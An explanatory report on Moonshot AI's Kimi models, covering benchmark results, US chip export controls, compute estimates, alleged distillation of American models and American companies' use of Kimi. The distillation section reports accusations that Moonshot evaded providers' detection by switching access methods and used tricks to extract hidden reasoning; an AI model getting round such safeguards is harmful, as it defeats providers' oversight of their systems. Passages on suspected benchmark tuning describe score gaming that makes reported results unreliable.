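# Moonshot AI in US-China competition: chips, American use of Kimi models and the policy debate

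## Moonshot AI, its Kimi models and the main views about them

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, under the name Kimi. Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded the company in 2023 and leads it. Alibaba and Tencent are among its main backers. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that a private funding round had valued Moonshot at about $50 billion and that the company was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027. Its American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Moonshot also sells access, but it publishes the models themselves too, and American companies have built products on them. US officials accuse Moonshot of making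 Kimi with restricted Nvidia chips and with outputs copied from American models.

### The models and the terms of the dispute

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K2 Thinking, which works through a problem at length before it answers, on 6 November 2025. K2.5, the version that the American coding company Cursor later built on, came out in January 2026, followed by K2.6. All of these had about one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) describes a network that contains 896 blocks called experts and uses 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so about 104 billion parameters are active. K3 therefore needs much less computation to run than its size suggests. Moonshot promised to publish the parameters by 27 July and did so that day, according to Cross's *Moonshot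 AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (2026).

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, are public in this way. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own machines, alter it, or use it as a base model, the starting point for further training. They don't have to send any data to Moonshot, and Moonshot cannot take the file back. *Kimi K3*, a page by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists K3's licence as allowing commercial use with restrictions. K3 is too large for a laptop, since the file takes up about 1.4 terabytes at the four-bit precision in which Moonshot ships it. NVIDIA tested the model on eight of its GB300 chips. A company without such hardware can rent K3 from a hosting provider.

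Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker one to produce similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of doing this on a large scale.

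Export controls are US rules on who can receive which advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, and they bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the GB300, to Chinese companies. Through remote access, a company can also rent computing time on such chips in a data center, often in a third country, so a ban on selling chips to China does not by itself determine which chips Chinese developers can train on.

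### How good Kimi is

The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025. It judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model, and still behind the leading American ones. Apart from two cybersecurity tests, its results were these (percentage of tasks solved):

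| Test | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge across languages) | 83.2 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
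| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight model (last column), on all six tests. This matters for the policy debate because at the end of 2025 an American company that wanted the best model it could download already had a reason to choose a Chinese one, even though better American models were for sale as a service. Results also depend on who runs the test. Moonshot had reported 71.3% for K2 Thinking and 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a gap of under four points. With CAISI's set-up, both models scored lower and the gap was almost seven points.

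K3 did much better. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of knowledge, coding and office work. It ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored three points higher, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. K3 answered 46% of one set of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6, but its hallucination rate, or how often it gave a false answer when it could have declined, rose from K2.6's 39% to 51%.

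Observers immediately disagreed about what the ranking meant. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought that a lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, estimated the lag at three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark detected some brittleness and suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, but the independent blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *On Kimi K3*. His evidence was a preliminary, unofficial estimate of another composite measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

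Later results partly support the doubters. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training (further training of an already trained model on particular kinds of task). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists it at 55 on the Intelligence Index, fourth overall, and the original K3 at 44. K3's score had fallen thirteen points since July, although the model had not changed, because Artificial Analysis had moved to harder tests. K3 scored 85% on an older version of one coding benchmark and 13% on a newer version.

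Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index again on 27 October, rebuilding it so that 60% of the weight rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train for. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The change in method alone widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall from three points to twelve.

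That is what one would expect if Kimi's scores were partly due to tuning, but it is not proof, because the new index also gives more weight to a kind of work at which Kimi is weak. Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, now counts for 15% of the index. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scores 38.1% on it and Opus 5.5 scores 63.3%. A difference of that size would account for nearly four of the twelve points.

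Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This made K3.1 Pro the highest-ranked model that anyone could download. The top of the ranking has since changed. By 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the first two places, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with Gemini 4 Carbon behind them at 60. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the leader a score of 65. If that score and K3.1 Pro's 46 come from the same version of the index, K3.1 Pro is now 19 points behind.

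### Four views of Kimi

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, see a repeat of Huawei. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report published by their committees on 20 November 2026, opens with "The United States has seen this movie before." In 2012 another House committee warned that network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE was a direct threat. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen tell a similar story about DJI's drones.

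The chairmen think AI models will be a worse problem than radios on cell towers, which an inspector can find. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from. They expect the harm to come later, when a Chinese developer tightens its licence or Beijing restricts access to the newest versions. They point out that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

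The comparison fits Kimi only in part. A company that holds K3's weights can keep running them without Moonshot, whereas the owner of a telephone network still needs its supplier. The company does depend on Moonshot for the next version, which matters because models go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis already marks K3 as deprecated. The price argument is weaker. At launch, K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, so an American company was already selling a stronger model for about the same price, though customers couldn't download or alter it.

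Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, the investor who has advised President Trump on AI, say that American models are ahead, that the alarm over Chinese ones is overdone, and that light regulation preserves the lead. If the lead comes from American companies' freedom to build quickly, rules written in a panic over one Chinese release could do more harm than the release itself. Events since July support their view. K3 came within three points of the top, and some analysts declared that China had caught up, but four months later new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all well ahead of Moonshot's best. CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's own department, had also found American models ahead a year earlier. But Moolenaar and Garbarino could accept all of this and still worry that a Chinese product is good enough to be adopted, since Huawei did not need the best equipment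 in the world to get into rural networks.

Lambert and other researchers who work on open models take Moonshot more seriously as a developer than either camp in Washington does. Lambert thinks K3 is too strong for distillation from American models to have contributed more than a relatively small part, and credits ordinary engineering. Moonshot says that changes to K3's architecture and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Lambert also describes Moonshot as short of chips, and says its researchers were shocked to hear how much computing power a single researcher at OpenAI might have. Lambert has heard that Chinese developers get meaningful amounts of computing power by skirting the export controls, but says that outsiders can measure very little of this.

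Lambert supports open models because they let almost any business adapt a model to its own work and because they keep power over the technology from concentrating in a few companies. Lambert agrees with Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, that free rivals reduce the leading companies' profit margins and so slow investment in the next generation of models, but regards the delay as a net good because it gives society time to adapt. Lambert still wants American companies to keep making the best models so that the United States can steer the technology and its values, and in 2025 started the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that can compete with the Chinese ones.

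Chinese officials and commentators call the American measures political. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, collects the main statements. On 27 July the Ministry of Commerce said American threats of investigation and sanctions over distillation had no factual or legal basis. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies argued that American companies can download open-weight models and host them themselves, that "national security" is a pretext, and that the measures partly aim to protect the high prices of American AI companies. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, said the inquiry into the delivery company DoorDash interfered with normal commercial decisions and would raise costs for Americans.

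Moonshot's own public case is about engineering. At K3's launch, it conceded that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" (quoted by Clark). With K3.1 Pro, it addressed one safety concern by saying that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

The charge of self-interest has some support in America. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026) that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. He is probably right, but a company with a commercial motive for complaining that someone copied its model can still be telling the truth.

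### Where the camps agree and where they part

The camps agree on more than their language suggests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accuses Moonshot of illicit copying but endorses open-weight models and ordinary distillation, so the administration objects to how Moonshot got its results, not to giving models away. The House chairmen find that the United States has no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones at the price and performance customers want, and they title their recommendations "Build the American Alternative". Lambert also wants an American alternative. The chairmen and the Chinese commentators both say that Kimi has American customers because its models are inexpensive and work well.

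The chairmen and Lambert disagree, however, about why Moonshot is open with its models. The chairmen see it as state strategy and cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of pairing cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Lambert, who has visited the company, thinks Chinese developers first published their models because they had no other way to win users, attention and feedback, above all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI only in the week of K3's launch. Both accounts may be right, since a government can adopt a practice that companies began for their own reasons.

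Evidence could narrow the disagreement on three questions. The first is whether Kimi's progress depends on restricted chips, outputs copied from American models, or Moonshot's own work. The second is how much American companies rely on Kimi in particular, rather than on Chinese models in general. The third is whether that reliance is dangerous enough for Washington to act against it.

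## Whether Kimi depends on restricted chips and copied American outputs

### Buying, importing and renting a chip

Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent time on Blackwell chips that it could not legally buy. Whether Moonshot broke American law therefore depends on both which chips it used and how it got access to them.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. This includes orders placed by a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore. Importing chips into China requires a licence too. In January 2026 BIS began deciding applications for some older chips, such as the H200 from the generation before Blackwell, case by case instead of presuming a refusal,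 according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Blackwell chips stayed off limits, and the administration reaffirmed the ban in a memo in May.

Renting was different because the chip never reached the customer. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Thai company could buy Blackwell chips for its own data center and rent them to Moonshot. In August 2026, a few weeks after K3 came out, US officials were still mapping how Chinese developers rented chips this way, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

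The November rule closes most of the gap, though it regulates the supply of chips rather than their rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers an operator who bought chips for other customers and later reassigns those chips to a Chinese one. Data centers that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

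"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At Nvidia's rated speeds, that is roughly 200 B300 chips. The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, so a Chinese developer could still rent smaller clusters from separate operators. These would be useful for running a finished model but much less useful for training a large new one, which takes many more chips constantly exchanging data. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

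Congress may go further. The House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would close the rental gap by statute, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In early December lawmakers were weighing stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A statute would matter even with the new rule in force, because an administration can withdraw a rule. The November rule formally scrapped one that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

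### The evidence about Moonshot's chips

The evidence for K2 is Moonshot's own technical report from July 2025, which describes training the model on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report is good evidence of which chips Moonshot used, but it isn't evidence that the company violated export controls, because Chinese companies could buy H800s until late 2023.

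The official allegation about K3 came on 22 July 2026, when Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios said this broke the export rules. Acquiring the servers would have required a licence, but using chips in Thailand would have been lawful, on BIS's reading since 2009, if a company without a Chinese parent owned them. The word "likely" suggests that Kratsios was inferring what Moonshot did with the chips.

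Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot answered requests for comment. Stan reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, objected to the proposed remedy and thought the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. This position suits Nvidia's interest in selling chips in China, and it does not address the factual claims about Thailand and the GB300 servers.

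The most detailed evidence comes from financing documents that Bloomberg obtained, described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought the servers, partly with a 200 million yuan bank loan, from a company that mainly sells alcohol. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US licence for them.

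Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and took no part in the financing. Its denial deserves some weight because Lingmeixin used the Moonshot contract as security for its loan, which gave it a motive to exaggerate or invent a famous customer. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, which could have been either a correction or a cover-up. Even if the documents are accurate, they cannot explain K3, which had come out the month before.

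The other reports rest on unnamed sources. In late July, The Information reported that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips for K4, a significantly larger model (Chen 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). On 6 November, Hess (2026) reported that Moonshot was looking to rent chips in Europe, which was still legal (*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, the same week BIS announced its rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

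Reuters, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips. That implies a current interval of about six months, which matches the gaps between K2, K2.5 and K3.

### How much computing power K3 needed

A rough calculation can test whether Moonshot could have made K3 without Blackwell chips. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token of training data, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. K3 has about 104 billion active parameters. For the number of tokens, 20 trillion is a plausible guess. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives 17.5 trillion for the main training stage of a far smaller model. The total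 is then:

6 × 104 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose that a B300 sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, a little over 40% of its rated peak in 16-bit arithmetic, and that an H800 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴. The 32 servers in Qingyang hold eight chips each, or 256 in all. They would need about 49 million seconds, which is more than a year and a half. The answer changes in proportion to the token count:

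| Training tokens | Time on 256 B300s | B300s needed for a 90-day run | H800s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 420 days | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 20 trillion | 560 days | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 40 trillion | 1,130 days | 3,200 | 8,000 |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the B300 figures by up to half. The training plan for a South Korean model provides a check that doesn't depend on an assumed chip speed. Its developers planned to train the model, which has 33 billion active parameters, for about 70 days on 512 B200 chips, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). K3 has just over three times as many active parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens would take about 440 days on 256 B200s.

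The Qingyang servers were therefore too few to train K3, even if Moonshot had rented them much earlier. They would be better suited to running a finished model. Based on NVIDIA's test of K3, each server could probably run one copy.

The table also shows that about 4,000 H800s, which Chinese companies could buy in 2023, would have finished K3's main training run in three months, so the model does not prove that Moonshot used Blackwell chips. But Moonshot also had to run experiments, post-train the model and serve its existing customers. If the main run used a fifth of its computing power during those three months, the company needed the equivalent of 8,000 B300s or 20,000 H800s. Moonshot is less likely to have had that many H800s to itself, so it probably used some newer chips. The calculation cannot show whether it bought or rented them, or whether some were Chinese.

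### Whether the controls are working

K3 itself is weak evidence that the controls have failed. Moonshot could have done the main training run on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, and any chips it rented in Thailand would show a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them. But if either Kratsios or the Qingyang documents are right, banned chips reached Moonshot despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China, according to Stan.

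The opposite reading is that Moonshot's search for chips shows the controls are limiting its supply. The search alone is weak evidence of this, because every leading AI company wants more chips, including American companies that can buy as many as they can afford. Prices are better evidence. Bloomberg estimated that the rent in Qingyang was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. For the same rental period, the $150 million that Moonshot was going to spend in Indonesia would have paid for about 2,700 chips at the American rate, enough to repeat K3's main training run in under two months, but only about 600 at the Qingyang rate.

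The controls seem to have raised Moonshot's costs without stopping K3. The new rule could do more, since it removes the cheap and legal way of getting Blackwell chips just as Moonshot plans a larger model. If the report about Indonesia is accurate, then in the week the rule was announced, it caused Moonshot to lose a cluster big enough to train another K3.

### The distillation charge

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic is one of the few parties in a position to know, but it competes with Moonshot and outsiders cannot inspect its logs.

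In July Kratsios added that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes a Moonshot campaign going back to at least mid-2025. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train K2, seeking skills such as software engineering and mathematics. They say Chinese developers in general get around American companies' restrictions through resellers and shared subscriptions, probably with Beijing's knowledge, and they call distillation the "critical core" of how these developers build models.

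Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to Kratsios that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Xian's dates are wrong. Fable 5 was already available before 12 June, when the US government put export controls on it and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Moonshot could have collected outputs before the suspension and again in the two weeks before it announced K3 on 16 July.

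Xian's argument still limits what Fable can have contributed. K3's main training run probably took months and must have been finished, or nearly so, by the time Moonshot could collect much from Fable. If Moonshot used Fable's outputs, it probably did so in post-training, where a developer can add new examples quite late. The timing doesn't rule out copying from the older models that the agencies say Moonshot copied, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been available since 2025.

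The researchers Shen quotes called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They complained that officials had given no evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The copyright point is a fair reply to talk of theft, but it does not answer the charge that Moonshot broke the terms of use. According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a summary of a post by Lambert, Lambert had drawn a related distinction in May between ordinary distillation and real abuses such as false identities and tricks to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Lambert argued that the phrase "distillation attacks" lumps them together.

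The advisory did little to answer the complaint about evidence. Its passage on Moonshot lists 18 models but gives no volumes, account records or sample outputs. The list also looks careless. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use for free, and it counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and its nickname, Nano Banana, as separate models.

The agencies' claim about DeepSeek is impossible as printed. They say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gives OpenAI's label for GPT-5, which includes the date 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 came out in early 2025, as the advisory notes. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their claim about Moonshot is at least possible, since GPT-4o came out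 in May 2024, more than a year before K2. Still, mistakes that anyone could have caught from public release dates are a reason to place little trust in the advisory's claims that outsiders cannot check.

If each of the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic reported yielded between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, Moonshot collected between 3 and 34 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of a 20-trillion-token training run. The agencies put the total for all six Chinese developers at "billions of tokens". A small amount of data can have a large effect in post-training, where good examples from a stronger model can teach a weaker one skills such as planning a long coding task. But the weaker model must already be good enough to learn from them, and reaching that level takes months of training on thousands of chips. Moonshot probably trained on the outputs of American models, and this probably made Kimi somewhat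 better, but Kimi depends on those outputs much less than on chips.

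## How far American companies use Kimi, and why

### Cursor and Composer 2

The best-documented American use of Kimi is Composer 2, a coding model launched on 19 March 2026 by Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere described the model as "frontier-level" and charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The launch post did not name the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

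A developer who posts as Fynn identified it within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local server. An outgoing request included a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", for Kimi K2.5 and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. VentureBeat reported that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, soon confirmed the finding, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

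The omission may have broken Moonshot's licence. The licence for the K2 models allowed commercial use of the weights, but required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. Cursor's investors valued it at $29.3 billion, so it very probably passed the revenue threshold. Moonshot did not object publicly. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the American hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". That partnership may have had its own terms on naming. Because Fireworks hosted the model, Cursor's users were sending their code to American companies, not Moonshot.

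Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest went into Cursor's own training. This is possible, but it implies a very large training run. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as many as K2, the base took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and Cursor's training took about 9 × 10²⁴. That is some 70% of the estimate for K3's main run. Cursor had about two months between the releases of K2.5 and Composer 2. To finish in that time at the chip speed assumed earlier, it would have needed about 1,700 B300s, or roughly half as many if it used 8-bit arithmetic.

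If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor had enough computing power to train a base model of its own. Starting from Kimi saved it many months and gave it the results of research it had not done. The quarter of the computing power that went into Kimi is therefore a poor measure of how much Composer 2 owes to it.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies K2.5 as the base model for Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor chose it after comparing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their programming knowledge, their ability to track a program's changing state, and how efficiently they ran. It then trained K2.5 further on a large collection of mostly code, using B300 chips, which Moonshot cannot legally buy. Finally, Cursor trained the model on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, rewarding correct and concise work. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark,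 up from 44.2 for its predecessor.

VentureBeat infers that Cursor chose K2.5 because it lacked American alternatives. In March 2026, Meta had not released the largest version of Llama 4, and Google's open Gemma 3 models stopped at 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used only 5.1 billion parameters per token, less than a sixth as many as K2.5. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which uses 12 billion per token, was released eight days before Composer 2, too late for Cursor to use. The inference fits Cursor's use of another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, in a small side experiment on training methods.

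Cursor used K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Anysphere told the House committees it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Anysphere has set no timetable. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August, so Cursor now shares an owner with an American model developer.

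### How Kimi reaches American users

The route by which Kimi reaches an American user determines who can see the data and who earns money:

| Route | Who can see the data | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own app or paid service | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| An American host | The host | The host, and probably Moonshot in the case of K3 |
| Downloaded weights | The company running them, plus its cloud provider if it rents machines | The owner of the machines, but not Moonshot |
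| A product such as Composer 2 | The product's maker and its host | The maker and its host, and possibly Moonshot |

Moonshot changed the terms in the second row with K3. The new licence requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 "for any commercial purpose" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This requirement covers any company that sells access to models as a service and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Interconnected (a newsletter, not Lambert's Interconnects) points out that almost every cloud company that resells models is over that limit, and predicts that Moonshot will take a share of the hosts' revenue. Companies can still run K3 internally for free, and a rule about displaying the name remains.

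Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups during the rush after K3's launch, so it has a practical reason to want other companies to host its models. But a hosting contract gives the US government a transaction it could try to block, while a download may not give it one.

American hosts signed up quickly or were ready in advance. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers were already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Together AI and Fireworks AI promote K3 with their own tests. NVIDIA has offered a trial version since 20 August, and its trial page still labels the licence "Modified MIT", a name Moonshot dropped for K3.

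Databricks, a large American data company, also offers Kimi models, but its terms forbid customers to use the models or their outputs to build, train or distill anything that competes with Kimi. The terms therefore rule out building a competing model on Kimi, as Cursor did, and distilling Kimi, as American officials accuse Moonshot of doing to Claude.

### How much use there is

CAISI found that in the month after K2 Thinking's release, people downloaded it from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, only 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss over the same period. The comparison with gpt-oss is partly unfair, because one version of gpt-oss is small enough to run on a laptop, while K2 Thinking needs a server. But R1 also needs a server, so size does not explain why people downloaded K2 Thinking so much less often than R1.

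A download count also misses most business use. Fireworks needs to download K2.5 only once to serve all of Cursor's users, and that download counts the same as one by a student who never opens the model. Download counts are an even worse measure of K3's use, because very few people have the hardware to run it.

Traffic through OpenRouter suggests more interest. K2.6 reportedly handled 1.88 trillion tokens there in its first week and ranked second among all models. At Moonshot's price of $4 per million output tokens, that usage would have cost at most about $7.5 million, and the true figure must be much lower because input tokens are cheaper. OpenRouter's figures also include customers outside the United States and leave out companies that deal directly with a host.

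The figure lawmakers cite most, 41% of downloads, covers all Chinese models. It includes Alibaba's Qwen family, which comes in many sizes, some small enough to run on a phone. The House Homeland Security Committee acknowledges in its report that much American use is hard to track.

Airbnb, one of the three companies in the House investigation, uses Qwen rather than Kimi. It runs customized versions on American servers, where one handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to Constantin. DoorDash does use Kimi. Its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, wrote in early July that the company delegates "lower-level work" to K2.6, Fortune (2026) reported. DoorDash told the committees that it had 25 Chinese model families in real use, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a low threshold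 for a company of its size, and the count does not show how much of the work went to Kimi.

Other cases are smaller or harder to see. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said in 2025 that his company had moved its work to K2 because the model performed better (The Wire China, 2025). Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, Inkling, Fortune reported. Inkling's link to Kimi would not appear in download or traffic counts. DoorDash has tested Composer 2.5, which is Kimi under another name.

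These cases show that some technically skilled American companies use Kimi for real work, but not that its use is common across the economy. Cursor is the only one known to have based a major product on Kimi.

### Whether Kimi saves money

David Sacks argues that Chinese models use so many tokens, and cost so much to host, that most of the apparent saving disappears. Price per token is misleading on its own, since a model at half the price per token saves nothing if it uses twice as many tokens.

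K3 is a good example. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, it wrote an average of 120,000 output tokens per task and K2.6 wrote 42,000, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3 and charged $4 for K2.6, so the output for one task costs:

K3: 120,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.80

K2.6: 42,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.17

K3 therefore costs almost eleven times as much as its predecessor on this measure, and its higher price per token contributes more to the increase than the extra tokens do. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, its best public model when K3 came out. At that price, the $1.80 spent on K3's output would buy 36,000 tokens, so Fable would be cheaper only if it did the task with less than a third of K3's output.

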